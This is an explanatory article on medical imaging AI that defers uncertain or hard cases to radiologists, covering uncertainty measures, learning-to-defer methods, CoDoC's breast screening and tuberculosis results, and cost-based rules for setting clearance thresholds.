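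Entropy is the same for A and B, but mutual information is higher for B, where one model may have detected something. Mutual information is zero for C because the models all give the same ambiguous score, so only the entropy or the score itself would lead to deferral. Neither measure identifies D, since models trained on the same images can make the same errors.

Sadib and colleagues used two checks on their thyroid scans. A radiologist reviewed any image with high disagreement, and the system made a suggestion on the others only if the estimated risk was very low or very high. In a retrospective test on 5,000 images, the system advised against a biopsy for 8.9%, including 14 of the 3,574 cancers. The highest class probability, which needs no measure of disagreement, was a better guide to errors than mutual information, which does measure it.

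A system can also flag a new study as unfamiliar when the model's internal numerical description of its images is far from those of earlier studies. This check would miss a subtle cancer in an otherwise ordinary mammogram and might flag a harmless change in image processing. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that uses such distances to adjust scores. It greatly improved calibration for AI that grades breast density on mammograms, made little difference on chest X-rays and worsened some results on tissue slides.

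All these measures concern only the AI's reliability. They don't show whether a human reader would do better on the same case. Some systems try to learn this from readers' past decisions.

### The Dutch test in breast screening

The study led by Verboom, published in *Radiology* in August 2025, tested a confidence measure in a full screening workflow. According to RSNA, the researchers used 41,469 examinations from 2003 to 2018, covering 15,522 women in the Dutch programme in Utrecht. Screening had detected 332 cancers in these women, and another 34 were interval cancers. The researchers split the women into two equal groups, using one to set the thresholds and the other to test the workflow.

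In *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, the AI first marked suspicious regions, then scored each region and combined the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the examination. The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty about the region scores, calculated for either the most suspicious region or all regions. Some measures used the spread of results from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, while others used the network's probability output.

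If the uncertainty exceeded its threshold, two radiologists read the examination, regardless of the AI's score. Otherwise the AI decided alone, using the score to clear the examination or recall the woman. The researchers chose thresholds that left the fewest examinations to radiologists without lowering detection or raising recall. Three of the eight measures allowed a useful division, and the best was the entropy of the mean score of the most suspicious region.

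| | Double reading | AI when certain, double reading otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The confidence measure separated easier cases from harder ones. The AI's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random examination with disease higher than a random healthy one, was 0.96 for the examinations on which it was certain and 0.87 for the rest. At the radiologists' specificity, the AI found 85.4% of the cancers in the certain group and double reading found 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was less certain, which were the ones the readers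 received.

The certain group had slightly more cancers than the uncertain group, 9.8 versus 8.6 per 1,000 examinations, because it included confident recalls. The AI alone decided 19% of all recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, so it cleared just under 38% of examinations. The researchers also proposed a version closer to pure autonomous clearance, in which the AI would decide only examinations with a low score and high certainty, and radiologists would read all others. AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes this proposal.

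The saving might be smaller in that version. When the researchers ignored uncertainty and had radiologists read every examination above a chosen score, the radiologists had to read 91.1% of examinations to keep detection and recall at similar levels. This comparison does not show how much of the saving came from the uncertainty measure, because the two workflows also differ in whether the AI can recall women. An AI that can recall women may find cancers that radiologists missed, which can make up for some of its false clearances, while an AI that only clears cases cannot do this.

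The study was a retrospective simulation, so it could not test how radiologists would behave on the remaining cases or how much time they would save. It covered one screening unit with equipment from one manufacturer. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports 6.6 cancers detected per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.5 to 7.7. The study found no significant difference in detection, but its results are too imprecise to establish that detection was equal.

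### Confident errors

A *confident error* is a wrong prediction made with high measured confidence. In the Dutch simulation, the workflow would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman with calcifications in her right breast. The AI gave her examination a score of 30 out of 100 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. One of the two original radiologists had also judged it negative, and she was recalled only after arbitration. She was diagnosed with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI on its own would have missed two other cancers, but their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98, so the workflow sent them to radiologists.

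A stricter threshold would have caught the cancer with an uncertainty of 0.57, but no threshold can catch every such case and still let the AI clear a useful number of women. Suppose 30 of the 600 cancers in the earlier example show no signs that the AI can detect. Their scores will be distributed like those of healthy women, so if the AI clears 60% of healthy women, it will also clear about 18 of these cancers. If it clears only 30% of healthy women, it will still clear about nine. The number reaches zero only when the AI clears nobody. Adding an uncertainty measure does not help if the measure depends on the same undetected signs.

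### Changes of scanner and population

Confident errors can become more common when images differ from those in the training set. In an extreme example from *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, a model recognised every case of diabetic eye disease in photographs from its own dataset but none of 457 cases from an outside collection, where it never gave the disease a probability above 0.17. The training cases were mostly advanced, and the outside photographs had a different colour cast. Correcting the colours restored only part of the performance.

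The thyroid system of Sadib and colleagues deteriorated less. When the researchers applied it without adjustment to 614 images from another collection, its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 and its calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190. It left 83.7% of the new images to radiologists, up from 31.1%, partly because the researchers used a stricter limit on disagreement. Deferring more cases is the safer response to unfamiliar images, but it removes most of the reduction in radiologists' work.

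Other systems' confidence does not fall when it should. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* includes a test on cancer slides from a different hospital system and concludes that models that defer uncertain cases become "over-confidently wrong" under such changes. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), one ensemble method became less accurate on altered medical data as it rejected more of the cases it rated uncertain, while the paper's proposed method performed better. On satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the benefit of deferring the least confident 10% of cases disappeared as image quality worsened.

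An AI's uncertainty measure can still help identify its errors when poor image quality makes it much less accurate. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested a model that outlines structures in images. Heavy noise and blur reduced the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones from 0.76 to 0.19. The chance that its uncertainty measure rated a wrong pixel as more uncertain than a correct one fell only from 0.77 to 0.66, where 0.5 would be random. Deferring uncertain pixels still removed few errors, because most of the pixels were now wrong.

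Roschewitz and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on possible remedies, from 420 models and eight tasks involving images such as mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models on images from new settings, especially when the researchers calibrated each model before combining them. But methods that improved calibration in new settings often worsened it in the original one. The study measured calibration and accuracy but not how many diseased cases a clearance rule would miss.

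A hospital could test the confidence measure on its own labelled cases, and *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* recommends monitoring a small labelled sample. But a small sample of cleared mammograms would reveal little, because if one in 1,000 contained a cancer, a random sample of 500 would probably contain none.

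## Systems that learn when to defer

When the AI is uncertain about a case, passing it to a human reader makes sense only if the reader is likely to do better, and the reader may find the case just as hard. *Learning to defer* methods estimate the accuracy of both the AI and the reader, using past cases with the reader's decision and the true diagnosis. The system defers a case when it estimates that the reader is more likely to be right than the AI.

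*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed the term "learning to defer" and illustrated it with skin cancer. If an AI is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, a rule based only on its confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty. The AI should also defer more cases of a condition that doctors know well than its own confidence would suggest.

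### The best rule for deferring

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved what the best rule is when every mistake counts equally. The system should defer a case if

P(reader is right | *x*) ≥ P(AI's best guess is right | *x*)

where *x* is everything the AI knows about the case, usually the image. The reader may know more, such as the patient's history, which raises the left-hand side. A service can also subtract a cost for the reader's time from that side.

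Older methods, known as rejection learning, compare the AI's confidence with a fixed limit. With a limit of 90%, the system would defer a case on which the AI has a 70% chance of being right and the reader 60%, and keep a case on which the AI has a 95% chance and the reader 99%. Both choices lose accuracy. Madras and colleagues showed that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the reader does equally well on every case. The Dutch breast workflow resembled rejection learning. Its researchers chose the uncertainty threshold by measuring the combined results, so the threshold reflected the readers' average accuracy, but the workflow could not predict which uncertain examinations readers would handle well.

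Because disease is rare in screening, a screening service needs a rule that gives a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm. Suppose the AI gives low scores to half of the 99,400 healthy women in the earlier example and to 12 of the 600 women with cancer. If the AI clears them all, it makes 12 mistakes. A reader who recalled only 2% of the healthy women in this group would make 994 mistakes, even if she found every cancer. A rule that counted every mistake equally would therefore let the AI clear the whole group, including the 12 women with cancer.

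### Training the AI and the deferral rule together

Madras and colleagues gave a neural network two outputs for each case, a probability of disease and a probability of deferral. Training then reduces the errors of the whole system:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − *s*) × AI's loss + *s* × reader's loss]

Here *s* is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if the AI decides it, and the loss is a penalty for being wrong. The AI's errors on deferred cases add nothing to the total, so training can focus on the cases the AI will decide. Real records of human decisions were hard to obtain, so the researchers simulated three kinds of decision-maker: one accurate, one strongly biased, and one whose accuracy varied between groups. Learning to defer made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both.

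Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral as one more possible answer. For mammograms, the network would have three outputs, "normal", "cancer" and "defer", which add up to 1. If *q* stands for an output, the loss on one training case is

loss = −log *q*(true diagnosis) − *r* × log *q*(defer)

where *r* is 1 if the reader was right about that case and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a high output for the correct diagnosis. The second rewards a high output for "defer", but only on cases that the reader got right.

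With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss leads to the best rule, a property statisticians call consistency. Suppose that, given the image, the chance of cancer is 30%, that of no cancer is 70%, and the reader has a 90% chance of being right. The ideal outputs are these three probabilities divided by their sum of 1.9, or 0.16 for "cancer", 0.37 for "normal" and 0.47 for "defer". The largest is "defer", as the rule requires.

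A simpler method would train the AI alone, estimate its accuracy and the reader's separately, and then compare them. Mozannar and Sontag used an invented example to show how this can fail. In it, the reader judges every case correctly in the larger of two patient groups. A simple AI trained on all patients looks for one dividing line that suits both groups and fails to separate sick from healthy in either. With joint training, the same AI can ignore the larger group and learn the smaller one. Joint training should help most when data are scarce or the AI is too simple to learn everything. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues later analysed this benefit mathematically in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) and designed ways to choose which cases to show the reader, so that training needs fewer human decisions.

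The theory behind joint training is stronger than the evidence for it in medicine. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays, but they used simulated experts.

### Adding a deferral rule to a finished AI

Joint training requires access to the diagnostic AI, which hospitals rarely have. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that regulation, intellectual property and limits on data sharing often leave a hospital with a "locked" product that it cannot retrain. The alternative is to leave the AI unchanged and train only a second, smaller model that decides when to defer.

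The simplest version sets two thresholds on the AI's score and defers the cases between them, which Madras and colleagues also tried. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues estimated the error of a finished model and compared it with the cost of asking an expert. *MPD²-Router* (2026), which describes a deferral system for glaucoma screening, reports that training the diagnostic model separately from the deferral rule also keeps a penalty for deferring from leaving that model poorly trained, as can happen when the two are trained jointly. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, produce a deferral score whose threshold a service can move without retraining, for example when fewer readers are available.

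*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* gives a medical example of the different strengths these methods try to use. When staging liver scarring, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the advanced stage, while the AI was better at recognising early disease. A decision model that divided the work between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

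But modelling the reader does not guarantee a better choice of cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared two learned deferral methods with several uncertainty measures on eye data. The uncertainty measures generally chose better cases to defer. The learned methods depended heavily on the penalties set for errors and deferrals, and they handled unfamiliar data worse than the uncertainty measures did. A network that learns to predict from images when readers will do well can pick up accidental patterns in the training set that may not hold at another hospital.

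Tests with real readers are also recent. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) claims the first evaluation of learning to defer on medical images with real human readings. CoDoC had used clinicians' actual decisions four years earlier, so the claim is true only on a narrow definition. Besides letting either the AI or a reader decide a case alone, the 2026 work adds a third option, in which a reader decides with the AI's guidance. The chest X-ray policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculated had the same three options.

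### How CoDoC chooses cases

Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, or CoDoC, is a deferral rule for finished AI products. It needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score *z* between 0 and 1, whether the reader recalled the patient, and whether the patient had the disease. It does not use the images. Researchers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind led the work, and Google funded it.

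CoDoC first sorts these *tuning* cases, which must be separate from those used to train the AI, into four groups according to whether the case was diseased and whether the reader recalled it. For each group, it estimates how common each score is using kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve over each case's score and adds the curves together. A plain count would be jagged, with gaps at scores that no case received. Wider curves give a smoother result, and the researchers chose the width by testing several on a further set of cases.

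The next step compares the AI's decision with the reader's at each score. Let *C* = 1 mean that the reader recalls the patient and *Y* = 1 that the patient has the disease. The AI alone recalls patients who score above a cut-off θ. The aim is to maximise

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on sensitivity.

Consider a score *z* below θ, where the AI would clear every case. Deferring these cases raises sensitivity by *p*(*z*, *C*=1 | *Y*=1), the share of all diseased cases that have this score and that the reader would recall. It lowers specificity by *p*(*z*, *C*=1 | *Y*=0), the share of all healthy cases that have this score and that the reader would recall by mistake. The gain from deferring is therefore

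gain below θ = λ·*p*(*z*, *C*=1 | *Y*=1) − (1 − λ)·*p*(*z*, *C*=1 | *Y*=0)

Above θ the AI would recall every case, so a reader can change the result only by passing some of them as normal. This helps healthy patients and harms diseased ones:

gain above θ = (1 − λ)·*p*(*z*, *C*=0 | *Y*=0) − λ·*p*(*z*, *C*=0 | *Y*=1)

The two formulas use one distribution for each of the four groups. Dvijotham and colleagues likewise state in the preprint that four conditional distributions completely determine what they call the *advantage function*. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive, and the scores at which it crosses zero are the edges of the *deferral region*. Typically, the AI clears cases with low scores, recalls those with high scores and defers those in between.

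### A worked example and the missing cost of reader time

The low-scoring group holds 2% of the cancers and 50% of the healthy women. If readers would recall 60% of the cancers in this group and λ is 0.5, whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how many of the healthy women they would recall.

| Healthy women in the group whom readers recall | Benefit: λ × share of all cancers found | Harm: (1 − λ) × share of all healthy women recalled | Gain from deferring |
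|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0060 | 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.0050 | +0.0010 |
| 3% | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0060 | 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.0075 | −0.0015 |

CoDoC would defer the group in the first case and clear it in the second. The break-even point is a recall rate of 2.4% among the healthy women.

Among the 100,000 women, the group contains 12 with cancer and 49,700 without. Deferring it would find about seven cancers but would also cause 994 false alarms if readers recall 2% of the healthy women. The rule still defers the group because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, and one cancer is 1/600 of sensitivity while one false alarm is only 1/99,400 of specificity. Setting λ = 0.5 therefore treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 166 false alarms. A service that would accept only 20 false alarms to find one more cancer should set λ at about 0.11.

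These formulas leave out reader time, although deferring the group requires 49,712 readings, or about 830 hours at one minute each. At a recall rate of 2%, the benefit of deferral exceeds the harm by the equivalent of about 199 false alarms. If the service counted each reading as equivalent to more than 1/250 of a false alarm, it would do better to let the AI clear the group.

CoDoC's reduction in workload is therefore a by-product of the AI's accuracy, because the rule keeps cases from readers only where readers would not improve the result. Dvijotham and colleagues say their framework supports a penalty on deferrals, but they leave health economists and individual hospitals to set its size. Other systems build in limits on readers' workload. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) lists one, DeCCaF, which also takes account of several experts.

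### Why small tuning sets matter

CoDoC's deferral rule depends on how often readers detect cancers that the AI scores low, and these cancers are rare even in large collections. For the UK test, the researchers trained the rule on 12,169 cases, of which 243 had cancer. A score band with 2% of the cancers would contain about five of them. If readers had found three of the five, the data would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The break-even recall rate in the worked example would then lie anywhere between 0.6% and 3.8%, too wide a range to determine whether to clear or defer the group.

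Threshold search, the method Leibig and colleagues used for decision referral, tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair with the best combined result. In a small set of cases, many pairs give the same result because no case's score falls between them. The search gives no basis for choosing among these pairs, although they would treat future patients differently. Smoothing gives a single answer by assuming that readers perform similarly on cases with similar scores.

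Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 cases. In one test, they adapted the rule to a new US population using only 40 local cases, and it still improved on both the AI and the clinicians there. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) says a few hundred examples are typically enough.

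Such small sets must contain far more disease than a normal screening list, since 300 ordinary mammograms would include about two cancers. The formulas allow this because they treat diseased and healthy cases separately, so they do not depend on how common the disease is in the tuning set. However, the cancers must be typical of those in the programme. A set that included only cancers readers had detected would make readers look almost perfect and provide no information about the ones they miss. Smoothing adds no information about the lowest scores. One of the US tests had 26 tuning cancers, and with that number there is a 59% chance that none would fall in a score band that holds 2% of all cancers. The estimate for that band would then come entirely from cancers with higher scores.

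### Results in breast screening

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. This period includes the next screening round, which helps explain why double reading had a sensitivity of only 67.6% in this test. The two US tests, one at a community screening centre and the other at NYU Langone Health in New York, used single reading. CoDoC can favour either sensitivity or specificity, so some tests have two results.

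| Test and method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **England** | | |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with the first reader only, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| **US community centre** | | |
| Single reading | 50.0% | 88.0% |
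| AI alone | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| CoDoC, favouring specificity | 50.0% | 91.2% |
| CoDoC, favouring sensitivity | 56.9% | 87.5% |
| **NYU Langone Health** | | |
| Single reading | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |

In England, the main reported result was 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with no more missed cancers and 66% less work for readers. The workload figure matches the fall in readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. However, the specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by about 21%. The 25% may come from a different setting of the system. Recalls fell by 15%, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. This percentage is smaller because recalls also include women with cancer, whose number did not fall. Any of these reductions would still be a substantial improvement.

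Dvijotham and colleagues also claim better accuracy than double reading for the version that defers to the first reader only, which needs 0.15 readings per case. Its specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. They counted a result as no worse if it was less than five points lower, a margin of about 21 of these cancers, which is generous for a screening programme. The results for deferral to double reading are more convincing because measured sensitivity did not fall.

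At the US community centre, CoDoC reduced recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 examinations and cut the number of readings by 55%. The developers had not trained the AI on this population, and its accuracy had dropped there. This suggests that a locally tuned deferral rule can partly make up for an AI's poor fit to a new setting.

The NYU test used a different developer's AI. CoDoC reduced readings by 53% and recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one cancer changes sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The test also counted a cancer only if a biopsy found it within 120 days of the mammogram, which favours readers because their recalls prompt most biopsies.

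CoDoC also improved the sensitivity, the specificity or both of every individual reader in the English data whose decisions it had not learned from. It deferred more mammograms from women over 70, although it had no information about age. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) also reports a test on CT scans for lung cancer, with 11% fewer false positives at the same sensitivity and 93% less work for clinicians.

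As in the Dutch simulation, the AI could also recall patients on its own. An English service that used it only to clear patients therefore could not assume the same sensitivity or the same reduction in readings.

### Tuberculosis and the limit of a single score

The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays from 23,954 people who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. People whose X-rays suggest tuberculosis go on to Xpert, a genetic test of sputum, which also served as the reference standard. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. The researchers tuned CoDoC separately for five commercial AI systems on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

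| AI system | Sensitivity, AI alone | Sensitivity, CoDoC | Specificity, AI alone | Specificity, CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Manufacturer 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Manufacturer 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Manufacturer 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Manufacturer 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

CoDoC gave a statistically significant improvement for the first three systems, with a radiologist reading between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. For the other two, specificity rose but sensitivity fell by at least a percentage point. A service can similarly trade sensitivity for specificity without a radiologist by raising the AI's own cut-off.

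To find out whether a better rule could have helped the two strongest systems, the researchers gave CoDoC advantages that no real service would have. They allowed it up to ten separate deferral regions and fitted it directly to the test cases, which gave an upper limit on what deferral by score could achieve in these data. For both systems, the limit was barely above the performance of the AI alone. The calculation covers only one set of patients and radiologists, so deferral might still help these products elsewhere. Services would find the same calculation a useful check before they adopt a deferral rule.

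The limit applies only to rules that use the AI's score alone. Suppose that an AI is right on 80% of the X-rays with a certain score. Half of these X-rays show one kind of shadow, and readers are right on 95% of them. The other half show another kind, and readers are right on 60%. Readers average 77.5%, so a rule that uses only the score leaves all the cases to the AI. A rule that could also recognise the shadows would send the first kind to readers and raise accuracy to 87.5%. Methods that learn from the image could offer this kind of gain, but the eye study found such methods less reliable on unfamiliar data.

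The tuberculosis test also leaves out the other diseases a radiologist may notice on a chest X-ray. An AI built for tuberculosis does not look for them.

### From past decisions to working readers

All of CoDoC's results come from retrospective simulations and share the usual weaknesses of that design. Dvijotham and Cemgil say the research was "purely theoretical" and did not take place in real clinical settings. In 2023 they were working with outside partners to evaluate the system further. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* and *MPD²-Router*, both from 2026, still describe CoDoC by its original results. Neither mentions a prospective test, though one may have been done.

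CoDoC assumes that readers will treat deferred cases as they treated similar cases in the past, and live use would test this. It learns from decisions that readers made on ordinary lists. Disease is more common on a deferred list, so readers may recall patients more readily. In the worked example, a rise in the recall rate from 2% to 3% was enough to turn a useful deferral into a harmful one. A service would need to collect readers' new decisions and retune the rule.

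Readers' accuracy also changes as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites readings of film mammograms in which sensitivity fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive cases. The researchers applied this pattern to simulated readers of another image collection. Their method, which accounts for how many cases a reader has already judged, outperformed the alternatives.

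*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) applied a similar idea to chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy changed over the working week. The system left more cases to the AI as the radiologist tired, while an ordinary deferral system deferred at an almost constant rate. In a screening service, a system that adjusts for fatigue might clear a mammogram on Friday that it would have deferred to a radiologist on Monday. Shorter reading sessions would deal with the same fatigue without leaving more mammograms unread by a radiologist.

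## How clearance thresholds are chosen

A service can set its clearance threshold by limiting the share of diseased cases that the AI clears (a sensitivity target) or by fixing the share of human readings it wants to save (a workload target). It can also require that the divided workflow miss no more disease than human readers miss now, or assign a penalty to every outcome and minimise the total. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) lists three similar options for models that may decline to answer: setting penalties, fixing the share of cases the model decides, and fixing its error rate.

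### Chow's reject rule

The cost approach goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in which Chow derived the best rule for declining to classify a case. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing the case on costs *c*, which is less than 0.5. If the probability of disease is *p*, calling the case normal costs *p* on average and calling it diseased costs 1 − *p*. The cheapest choice is therefore:

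- call it normal if *p* < *c*
- call it diseased if *p* > 1 − *c*
- pass it on if *p* lies in between.

Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2, the model decides only when it is more than 80% sure. That would be far too lax for screening, where a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. If a missed cancer counts as much as 2,000 readings, then by the same reasoning the model should clear a case only when the risk of cancer is below 1 in 2,000. Like other forms of rejection learning, Chow's rule assumes that readers do equally well on every case.

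*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the probabilities need not be accurate everywhere, as long as they place each case on the correct side of the threshold. Even this is hard to check in screening, because 10,000 mammograms with a cancer risk of 1 in 2,000 would contain only about five cancers.

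Chow's rule covers only cases that are ambiguous to the model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats unfamiliarity as a separate reason to pass a case on.

### A cost rule for clearance

A human reading is useful if the patient has a disease that the reader would catch. It also takes time and may cause a false alarm. For cases with a given AI score, let *p* be the risk of disease, *d* the chance that readers would recall a diseased case, and *f* the chance that they would recall a healthy one. Let *V* be the value of catching the disease and *r* the cost of the reading, both measured in false alarms. The AI should clear the case if

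*p* × *d* × *V* < *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

When disease is rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so a case is worth clearing if its risk is no higher than about (*r* + *f*) / (*d* × *V*). CoDoC's deferral region comes from the same comparison, with *r* set to zero.

*Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) puts the value of finding a cancer in breast screening at roughly 162 false alarms in the United States and 111 in European double reading. Both figures come from the number of extra false alarms radiologists accept to find one more cancer. If experienced readers already strike the best balance, that number shows what they think finding the cancer is worth.

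For *d*, *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that US radiologists had recalled 30 (61%) of the 49 women with cancer whose mammograms an AI scored lowest. For *f*, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) reports that Swedish double reading had falsely recalled about 1% of women with low AI scores. The weight of a double reading relative to a false alarm is harder to set. In the Norwegian figures of Hovda and colleagues, radiologists took about as long to examine one recalled woman as to do 30 double readings. A false alarm also causes anxiety and sometimes a biopsy, so a double reading should have less than 1/30 of the weight of a false alarm.

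The table gives the highest risk worth clearing with *V* = 111 and *f* = 1%.

| | Readers would catch 60% of these cancers | Readers would catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reading costs nothing | 0.15 per 1,000 | 0.30 per 1,000 |
| Double reading costs 1/30 of a false alarm | 0.65 per 1,000 | 1.3 per 1,000 |

The average risk in the running example is 6 per 1,000, so the rule sets the limit for clearance at between a fortieth and a fifth of the average. The limit doubles if readers would catch half as many of the low-scoring cancers. A service can use past readings to estimate the share that readers would catch, but it stops collecting this evidence once the AI starts clearing cases.

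The risk limit applies to cases just inside the threshold. The average risk among all cleared cases is lower than theirs, so a service that compared the average with the limit would clear too many.

Fan and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration and a university, explain why judging these systems requires an exchange rate between cancers and false alarms. In a retrospective simulation where the AI only clears cases, sensitivity cannot rise and specificity cannot fall, so these changes alone don't show whether the system is an improvement. They applied their exchange rate of 162 to an earlier US simulation on 26,540 mammograms. Clearing 30% of the mammograms lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 88.0% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.8%, a small net loss that chance could explain. Clearing 40% or more produced a loss too large to attribute to chance. Their calculation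 leaves out the reading time saved, which might justify a small loss.

### The same mammograms under five rules

Bernstein and colleagues published enough detail to compare the approaches on one set of data. They used 114,229 screening mammograms from a single US centre, read between 2006 and 2023, including 864 from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They scored each mammogram's risk with Mirai, an open-source AI, and calculated results for the no-extra-misses rule and for Youden's J, the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The other rows are calculated from their counts.

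| Rule | Clearance rate | Cancers cleared | Of these, cancers radiologists had recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost, with a cancer worth 162 false alarms and free reading | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitivity target: clear at most 5% of cancers | 29% | 31 | 18 |
| No extra missed cancers, if readers improve on the remaining cases | 36% | 49 | 30 |
| Workload target: halve the readings | 50% | 98 | 56 |
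| Youden's J | 75% | 223 | 141 |

The clearance rate ranges from 10% to 75% even though the AI, the women and the radiologists are the same. The rate that minimizes cost also depends on the price of reading, and jumps to 29% if one reading costs more than about 1/17 of the cost of a false alarm.

Youden's J, which Bernstein and colleagues call "mathematically optimal", is optimal only if clearing one woman with cancer is no worse than having a radiologist read the mammograms of 131 healthy women, the number screened for each woman with cancer. Those readings would take about two hours at a minute each and cause around nine false alarms. Few screening programmes would knowingly accept that trade-off.

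The no-extra-misses rule allows for radiologists getting better at finding cancer once the AI has removed many normal studies. At a clearance rate of 36%, the AI clears 30 cancers that radiologists had recalled, and radiologists had missed 129 of the cancers that remain. If they now found 30% of those 129, they would make up for the loss. The 30% is an assumption, and the permitted clearance rate depends on it. If they found 10% of the missed cancers, the permitted rate would be 21%, and if they found 70%, it would be 53%. If they did not improve at all, no clearance threshold in the published table would pass, since even the lowest clears two cancers that they had recalled. A service using this rule would first have to measure how its readers perform on the deferred list.

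### The trade-off in 2,652 mammograms

A workload target is attractive because a service can meet it without knowing how much disease it misses. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) measured how many cancers would be missed at different workload savings. The study used a commercial AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of normal mammograms at each score. Some of the researchers worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI. Clearing mammograms with scores up to 2 reduced the workload by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers, while clearing scores up to 5 reduced it by 47% and missed 7%.

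Applied to 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, these shares give the following figures.

| Scores | Mammograms cleared | Cancers cleared | Cancers per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 17,000 | 6 | 0.35 |
| 3–5 | 30,000 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 1–5 together | 47,000 | 42 | 0.9 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 nearly triples the number of cleared mammograms but multiplies the false clearances by seven. Under the cost rule, a service whose readers would catch 60% of the cancers in falsely cleared mammograms should clear scores 1–2 if a double reading costs 1/30 as much as a false alarm. If reading is free, it should clear nothing. It should clear scores 3–5 only if its readers would catch far fewer of these cancers, around 30%.

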